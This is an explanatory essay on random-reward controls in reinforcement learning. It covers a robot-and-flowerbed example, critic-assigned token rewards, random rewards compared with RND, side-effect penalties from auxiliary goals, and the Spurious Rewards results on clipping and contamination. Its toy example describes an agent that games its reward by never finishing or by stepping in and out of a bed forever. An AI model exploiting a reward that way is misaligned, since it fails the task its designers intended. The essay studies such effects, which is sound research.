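A robot that never reaches the goal collects c forever, which is worth 10c. When c is above 1/9, reaching the goal is worth less than that, so the robot does best never to finish.

| Average reward per move | Short route | Long route | Never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.557 | 0.356 | −0.500 |
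| 0 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 1.417 | 1.528 | 2.000 |

When the random reward averages 0.2, the robot can wait at the start and trample no flowers. A researcher who counted only trampled flowers would then conclude that random rewards protect them. Counting deliveries as well would expose the mistake, and subtracting the average from the random reward would prevent it.

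Shuffling can also give misleading results. Suppose the designer's real reward is a penalty of 0.5 for entering the bed. If the researcher shuffles rewards within each episode, the penalty lands on one of the short route's four moves at random. After discounting, it lowers the short route's return by 0.43 on average, to 0.299. The robot still goes round the flowers, because every trip through the bed includes a penalty. This control tests whether the timing of the penalty matters, but it preserves most of the reward's content.

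Shuffling the penalties between episodes removes their link with the flowers. If the robot takes each route equally often, there is one penalty for every ten moves, an average of −0.05 per move. The short route then leads by 0.201 instead of 0.139 (first row of the table). Spreading the penalties evenly makes the robot more likely to trample the flowers, because shorter routes incur fewer penalties.

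The researcher could instead draw a number between −1 and 1 before training, with every value equally likely, and add it to the reward whenever the robot enters the flower bed. If the number is below −0.154, which happens in 42% of draws, the robot goes around the bed. If it is above 0.19, which happens in about 40% of draws, the robot earns more by stepping in and out of the bed forever than by delivering the parcel. In the remaining 17%, the robot crosses the bed to deliver the parcel.

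A single run with this control has a 42% chance of protecting the flowers by luck. If a real reward protected them in three runs out of three, random draws would do the same 8% of the time, or 1.4% of the time for five runs out of five. A fixed random reward therefore needs many separate draws, and repeating the training with the same draw doesn't help.

### A critic's rewards given to random words

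An experiment with language models gives clear evidence that the content of a reward matters. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write text with qualities such as a positive tone or a lack of toxic language. Such training normally gives a model one reward at the end of each text, which carries little information about which words were responsible. The researchers gave a second language model, the critic, a description of the task, a few worked examples and the finished text. The critic picked out the parts responsible for the score, and each token (a word or piece of a word) in those parts then earned an intrinsic reward.

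In the detoxification task, GPT-2 Large was trained with PPO, and GPT-3.5 served as a fixed critic. GPT-2 Large continued sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with 85,000 openings for training. The Perspective API scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the extrinsic reward was 1 minus that score. The extrinsic reward had a weight of 1, and the critic's rewards had a weight of 0.5.

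A plot of average extrinsic reward against the number of training samples showed that the model learned from far fewer samples with the critic's rewards than with PPO alone. The trained models were then tested on 10,000 non-toxic openings, with 25 continuations sampled for each.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Chance of at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 0.527 | 52.0% |
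| PPO with the extrinsic reward | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| PPO with the critic's rewards added | 0.133 | 0.7% |

For the random control, Cao and colleagues kept a running estimate of the share of tokens that the real critic rewarded:

P_new = α × (rewarded tokens / all tokens) + (1 − α) × P_old

Each token then received an intrinsic reward with probability P, regardless of its content. For example, if α is 0.1, the old estimate is 10%, and the critic picks out 4 of the 20 tokens in a text, the new estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. The model would then get about two rewards at random positions in the next 20 tokens. As the critic's rate changed during training, the random rate followed it. All other settings stayed the same.

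The random rewards did not improve the learning curve. Extra rewards alone therefore can't explain the gain, so the critic's choices must have mattered. The researchers conclude that their method works mainly because the critic assigns credit accurately, meaning it rewards the right tokens.

The control doesn't fully establish that explanation. A critic may pick out more tokens in a toxic text than in a harmless one, so its rewards can also provide a second judgement of the whole text. Random assignment removes both this judgement and the choice of tokens. In the main experiment, the critic's rewards worked better than the extrinsic reward even when the model trained on them alone, which suggests that the second judgement had some value. Shuffling the critic's rewards within each text would keep the overall judgement but remove the choice of tokens, showing how much that choice mattered.

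In another experiment, five people rated 200 samples of Reddit post summaries. They scored the critic-trained model's summaries above those from PPO alone for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy. The random control covered detoxification, where a program scored the outputs. The study therefore has evidence that the content of the rewards mattered in one task and that people liked the results in another, but no experiment tested both together.

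### Random rewards that rival novelty bonuses

In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal used random rewards to question a common explanation of why RND works. The explanation is that RND gives higher rewards for unfamiliar states, and the agent explores because it seeks them out.

They first trained an agent on RND's reward alone in a simple grid world. The reward for a state should fall as the agent gains experience, but in some places it rose. In one corner it was 0 after 10 episodes and nearly 0.2 after 20. The agent was also poor at collecting the reward, which kept changing faster than the agent could adapt. After 20 episodes, a policy that moved at random would have earned 21.5, while the trained agent earned 0.62.

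The researchers then tested random rewards on 13 Atari games in which RND clearly outperforms plain PPO. Their main version used potential-based shaping with a meaningless potential computed by a network with random weights. Every few rounds of training, they drew new random weights for the network's last layer, so the agent never had long to pursue any one pattern.

The results are scaled so that plain PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, PPO scored 0.1 points, RND 2,496 and the random potential 546, so the random potential's scaled score is 0.22. The table shows the average of the middle half of all runs, with five runs per game.

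| Added reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| RND | 1 |
| Random potential, redrawn during training | 0.73 |
| Random potential, never redrawn | 0.37 |
| Random function of the next state, redrawn | 0.40 |
| Random function of the next state, never redrawn | 0.45 |
| Independent noise at each step | −0.15 |

The conclusion depends heavily on which random reward serves as the control. If the researchers had tried only independent noise, they would have found that random rewards slightly hurt performance and might have credited RND's whole gain to novelty. The redrawn potential achieved 73% of that gain without measuring novelty. It beat RND on seven of the games and plain PPO on ten. Its average reward was almost exactly 0 in every game, so it can't have worked by rewarding the agent for staying alive.

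Mahankali and colleagues suggest that RND and the random potential both help by changing the reward in a way that depends on the state. Independent noise averages out over repeated visits to a state, but a random function keeps pushing the agent toward the same states until the researchers redraw it. In the flowerbed example, adding a coin toss to the reward on every move doesn't change the robot's preferences, while attaching a random number to the bed gives the robot a new reason to visit or avoid it.

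RND still had a small advantage. A run with the random potential beat a run with RND about 41% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. RND also did much better in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. The researchers think this is because RND's reward tends to fade during training while the random potential keeps changing at full strength, which may stop the agent from remembering promising places. A closer control would reduce the random reward at the same rate as RND's.

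The researchers also tuned the random potential by trying 12 combinations of its size and redrawing interval on Venture, one of the 13 test games, and keeping the best, while RND used settings from earlier work. Scores for single games also varied widely. Independent noise did worse than plain PPO overall, but in Tennis it scored 9.0 points, against 4.6 for RND and −0.1 for plain PPO. With only five runs per game, the overall scores are more reliable than the score for any single game.

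These results concern exploration, so they give no reason to expect that random numbers could replace a penalty for trampling flowers or a critic's judgement of toxic language. A novelty bonus only has to get the agent to try things, which a disturbance may do well enough, but a penalty for trampling flowers has to identify the flowers.

### When several bonuses work equally well

A related test varies an intrinsic reward without making it random. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to carry out simple science experiments in a text-based world. The agent kept written tips from earlier attempts and earned an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward was 1 divided by the number of similar states the agent had already met.

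On a paint-mixing task, the researchers tried halving the intrinsic reward, doubling it, replacing it with RND and removing it. Halving it made learning slower but smoother, and doubling it made learning slightly unstable. All the agents with an intrinsic reward reached a similar final performance, while the agent without one stopped improving at a lower level.

In this experiment, the exact size and formula of the novelty reward made little difference to the final result on the task. Every version that succeeded rewarded novelty, and none was random, so the results leave open whether the agent needed information about novelty or only some extra reward.

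*Generative Augmented Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) included a control closer to that question, a constant intrinsic reward. Agents learned to find several goals in a large grid and to reach each one in proportion to its reward. Three novelty bonuses, including RND, all worked well, and RND was fastest. The constant reward did worse. The researchers compare it to sometimes acting at random, which they say is a less efficient way to explore than using a novelty bonus.

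In that grid, novelty worked better than a constant reward. But a constant reward favours no state over another, so comparing against it can't rule out the kind of disturbance that Mahankali and colleagues studied. Neither experiment included a random function of the state, the type of control that came closest to RND on the Atari games.

### Random goals that limit side effects

Random goals can also be part of a method. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation, which is meant to keep agents from causing damage that designers forgot to penalise. It gives the agent auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve them. In small test worlds, this made agents more careful even when the goals were random and carried no information about what the designer wanted.

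For an action a in state s, the agent learns from

R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here R is the task reward, N is the number of auxiliary goals and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could get on goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal. The agent never receives the auxiliary rewards, but it is penalized when an action makes those goals easier or harder to achieve than doing nothing would.

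Suppose a random goal gives a reward of 0.1 per step while the flowers are standing. If the robot does nothing, it can keep earning this reward forever, for a discounted total of 1. If it crushes the flowers, it can earn only the 0.1 for the current step, so the penalty is 0.9 when λ is 1. After discounting, the penalty lowers the short route's return by 0.81, to −0.081, so the robot goes around the flowers. Any reward above 0.017 per step would be enough. A goal unrelated to the flowers would not protect them.

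*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds with living cells that can spread, die or form patterns. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The researchers also measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, which didn't count towards its reward.

The experiment used a single auxiliary goal, which was less random than the paper's phrase "randomly generated" suggests. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each of the agent's observations into one number, which became the goal's reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn, and then trained on the task with the penalty.

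On the four tasks, the agent's side effects were 28%, about 75%, 63% and 39% of plain PPO's. It earned more task reward than PPO on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. The researchers also tried a truly random goal, which combined the pixels of a shrunken image using random weights. It cut side effects by 48% on one task but only slightly on the others. This comparison works like a random baseline for the trained network and suggests that much of the benefit came from what the network had learned about the world.

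Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal can work because destroying things makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue one goal may therefore preserve its ability to pursue others, including those the designer forgot. This makes the random goal a rough way to detect lasting change. In a random-reward baseline, by contrast, researchers use random numbers because they should carry no information about such change.

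Even so, a random baseline could help explain these results. The agent sometimes learned the task faster with the penalty, and the researchers suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward. Training another agent with the same penalties shuffled between episodes would show whether the content of the penalties caused the faster learning. The test would have to measure task reward as well as side effects, because the agent stopped moving when λ was too large.

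Even with random goals, the designer must choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original version of the method gives no principled way to do this and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Because the penalty applies to any change in what the agent could achieve, it can also discourage improvements that people would welcome. For example, a robot that revived dying flowers could incur a penalty for making the random goal easier to achieve.

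## Why do random rewards sometimes improve a model?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer according to a coin toss instead of whether it was correct. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has 7 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which built it for mathematics. The test, MATH-500, contains 500 problems in areas such as algebra and number theory. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. The table shows its gains after 300 training steps, taken from the first version of the paper (June 2025).

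| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss says so | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The abstract of the revised version (February 2026) repeats the figures for random and correct rewards. The ranking of the lower rows depends on when training stops. In the first version, the score with the format reward fell from 71.4% at step 150 to 63.2% at step 300, while the score with the random reward rose from 65.0% to 70.8%.

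By contrast, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI made significant gains only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Even a smaller Qwen model built for mathematics needed more than 100 training steps to benefit from random rewards, and gained only 4.9 points on a second test.

### How GRPO uses rewards

When a program can check an answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. The model writes 16 answers, and each one gets an advantage:

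A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

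This rules out the explanation that random rewards encourage computer code simply because most of the model's answers contain it. The rewards do land mostly on answers with code, but so do the zeros, according to the slides for *Spurious Rewards*. If 10 of the 16 answers contain code and half of all answers receive a reward, about 5 answers with code become more likely and about 5 become less likely.

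The frequency of the random rewards affected how quickly accuracy rose but made little difference to the total gain. Shao and colleagues gave each answer a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 percentage points in every case. At 0.1%, only about one group of answers in 63 contains any reward. A chance of zero produced no change, as the formula predicts.

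### How clipping can strengthen a habit

If the advantages cancel on average, something else in the algorithm must give training a direction. The researchers' candidate is clipping, the limit on policy changes that GRPO shares with PPO. Let R be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answers. For each token, GRPO maximises

min( R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

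The clip function replaces R with the nearest limit if R lies outside the range. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. R began at 1 for each batch of answers, and it could change because they used each batch for eight updates.

Under random rewards, a token is as likely to receive a push up as a push down. Clipping removes some of these pushes.

| R for the token | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect |
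|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises its probability | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises its probability | Lowers its probability | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers its probability | Down |

So far this only pulls each token back towards its old probability, without favouring any token. The bias arises because a probability can't exceed 1. A token that started at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before R passed 1.2, so it never gets the average downward push, but it does get the upward push whenever it falls below 0.68. Any token that started above 0.833 can likewise get the upward push but not the downward one. A token that started at 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.024.

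Suppose noise moves the 0.85 token to either 0.99 or 0.66. The average push is zero at 0.99 and upward at 0.66, so the token tends to gain probability. If noise moves a token from 0.5 to either 0.62 or 0.38, the two pushes oppose each other. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so small gains for likely tokens can build up.

Random rewards with clipping could strengthen a delivery robot's existing habit in the same way. If the robot already drove through the flowerbed on 90% of its trips, the rewards would tend to raise that figure. The same would happen if it already went around the flowerbed on 90% of its trips, and the rewards would then seem to have taught it to avoid the flowers.

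Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this kind of drift in a much simpler setting, where several algorithms chose between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, but a plain policy gradient method did not. When they trained language models with two other algorithms, RLoo and REBEL, random rewards left performance unchanged. These results support the view that the choice of algorithm matters, whatever the details of the mathematics test.

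### What happened without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code, enlarged the batch used for each update, and reduced the number of problems answered at a time. Each of the last two changes left only one update per batch of answers, so R was always 1 and was never clipped.

Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, and the average probability of the model's tokens also rose. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly level, and repeated runs showed no meaningful improvement on average. But results varied widely among the runs with clipping deleted from the code, and a few reached high accuracy by chance. Clipping may therefore explain why the gain was reliable.

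The other two sets of runs were steadier, but they are weaker evidence because they made an eighth as many updates, which gave the model less opportunity to change in any direction. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the June 2025 version of their paper, but in the abstract of the February 2026 version they present clipping bias as the explanation.

### Why the habit helped only some models

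Strengthening a habit raises a model's score only if the habit leads to right answers. Shao and colleagues most closely studied "code reasoning", in which the model writes a Python program and then makes up its output because it cannot run the program. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, predicted the output 10.816653826391969 and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

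The table, from the June 2025 version, shows how often untrained models did this on MATH-500 and how well it worked. For the last column, the researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change in score when made to use code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
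| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | None | 36.8% | −21.6 |

One table in the paper lists the first model's accuracy without code as 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%.

During training with random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code rose to as much as 95.6%. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised its score to about 59.5%, accounting for 10 points of the 21.4-point gain. This estimate is rough because the problems the model initially answered in words may differ from the rest. Making the model use code without any training raised its score by 15 points. Both figures are smaller than the full gain, so something besides code probably contributed.

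The model may have learned to stop repeating itself. A reward for any answer without heavy repetition also improved the two Qwen models built for mathematics. Learning to state the final answer in the expected form could have helped too.

Shao and colleagues also withheld rewards from answers that contained code. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the incorrect reward still helped on MATH-500 and the correct reward still worked. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which does worse with code than without it, gained 8.9 points from a format reward under this rule. They report this test for those three rewards but not for the random one, so the main evidence linking code to the random-reward gain is that the two rose together.

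### Had the model seen the test problems?

If a model's original training data included the test problems, even random rewards might be enough to make it recall the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for such memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and gave the right answer in 53.6% without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

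This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. To find out whether that explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained the model on 700 problems of 5 steps, or 700 of 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. The answers were often long decimals that the model rarely got exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

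reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|error|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|error| / |correct answer|, 1)

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.899 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

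Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, meaning that the training data included test problems. But their experiment changed the kind of problem as well as its novelty. Long arithmetic calls for different skills from competition mathematics, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random reward was always 0 or 1. Shuffling the partial-credit scores among the answers would have been a closer control.

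A competition that sets new problems every year allows a better comparison. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 examination, which was held after the model's release, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. When Wu and colleagues gave the model 60% of each problem's text, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones. Each examination has only 30 problems, but these results fit the contamination account.

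Memorised answers can't fully explain the improvement. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorised answer wrong. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised ways of solving familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers.

Contamination and clipping can also work together. Wu and colleagues observe that memorised answers consist of tokens that already have a very high probability under the model, and clipping favours such tokens. In their 10-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping's opposing effects cancel out.

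*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, because a model that had learned to reason better would also correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong.

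### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the size of the gains. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including that of Shao and colleagues, and compared the models' scores before training with those published by Qwen's developers. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much lower than the official ones, so it was unclear how much the training had achieved. Better prompts, settings and programs for extracting answers could have produced some of the improvement without any training.

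Shao and colleagues' own appendix supports this criticism. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers in a readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From a study of evaluation methods | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

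With the placeholder text as its prompt, the untrained model scored within 2 points of the 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The placeholder was the best of five prompts, so its score may be partly luck, and the researchers say that random text doesn't always help. Readability explains only part of the differences in accuracy, since the prompt with the most readable answers didn't score highest.

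Wu and colleagues found a related problem with the chat template, the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to use the template, and adding it sharply lowered the model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training came from learning the template, which returned the model to about the score it had without one.

### Gains in models with no reported contamination

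Other researchers dispute that the effect is confined to contaminated models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) extends the tests to Llama and to QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, because nobody had reported contamination in either. The paper reports that random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen-Math, and that stronger models are more likely to benefit. A lack of reported contamination is weaker evidence than a direct check, although Wu and colleagues' test does suggest that Llama had memorised little of MATH-500.

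This finding seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' Llama results, but Llama models differ in size and training. Shao and colleagues noticed that smaller models were less likely to benefit. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also link such conflicting results to how well a model already suits its task.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also examines entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It finds that clipping mainly affects entropy, but lower entropy alone doesn't make answers better. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, moving to 90% and 10% raises its accuracy only when the first answer is right. Explaining the gains therefore requires a reason why the model's preferred answers were good, which the accounts based on code and memory are meant to provide.

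The paper also associates smaller groups of answers with less stable training. With 16 answers per problem, a coin toss for each answer usually rewards about half of them. With 4, about 6% of groups get no reward, even if they contain right answers.

### Controls for training language models

Training with the correct reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% with the default prompt to 78.5%. Training with a random reward raised it to 70.8%, a gain about three-quarters as large. Relative to the starting score with the placeholder prompt, correct rewards gained 9.7 points and random rewards gained 2.0. Correct rewards lead by 7.7 points from either baseline, so a random control gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the starting score.

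That lead doesn't exactly measure what the correct reward's content contributed. Correct rewards also encourage code in this model, because its answers with code are more often right, so they might have produced much of the same gain without clipping. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can't credit all 29.1 points to the reward's content. Training with correct rewards and no clipping would help separate the two effects.

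Four controls deal with the main rival explanations.

| Control | What it checks | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Several model families | Whether the gain depends on one model's habits | Code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B but hurts several other models |
| Problems written after the model's training | Whether the model is recalling answers | Gains on the 2024 examination largely vanished on the 2025 one |
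| Random rewards at the same rate and on the same scale as the correct ones | Whether the frequency or size of rewards matters | The arithmetic test compared partial credit with a coin toss |
| The untrained model with its best prompt | Whether the gain needs training at all | Placeholder text added 19.4 points |

A model trained on correct rewards earns them more often as it improves, so the rate of random rewards has to rise to match, as in Cao and colleagues' control. Researchers also need several runs, because random rewards without clipping sometimes succeeded by luck. They should choose the stopping point in advance, and they should pick the best prompt on separate problems so that the untrained model doesn't benefit from a lucky choice.

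The effect of random rewards on one model is weak evidence about their effect on another. If random rewards do nothing for Llama, a researcher who trains Qwen still has to test them on Qwen as a control. *Spurious Rewards* recommends, in the summary of its 2026 conference version, using such baselines as a routine diagnostic, along with tests on diverse models.

All of these experiments concern mathematics, so they don't establish how often random rewards would improve a model's moral or safety scores. The clipping argument does suggest that if a model already refuses most harmful requests, random rewards might make it refuse more. A researcher who hadn't run a random-reward control would then credit the safety reward. A change against the model's starting tendency is harder to explain by random rewards. For example, An and Du's utilitarian training overcame their model's initial leaning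 towards virtue ethics, which suggests that the labels mattered. Training the same model with random rewards would test that directly.
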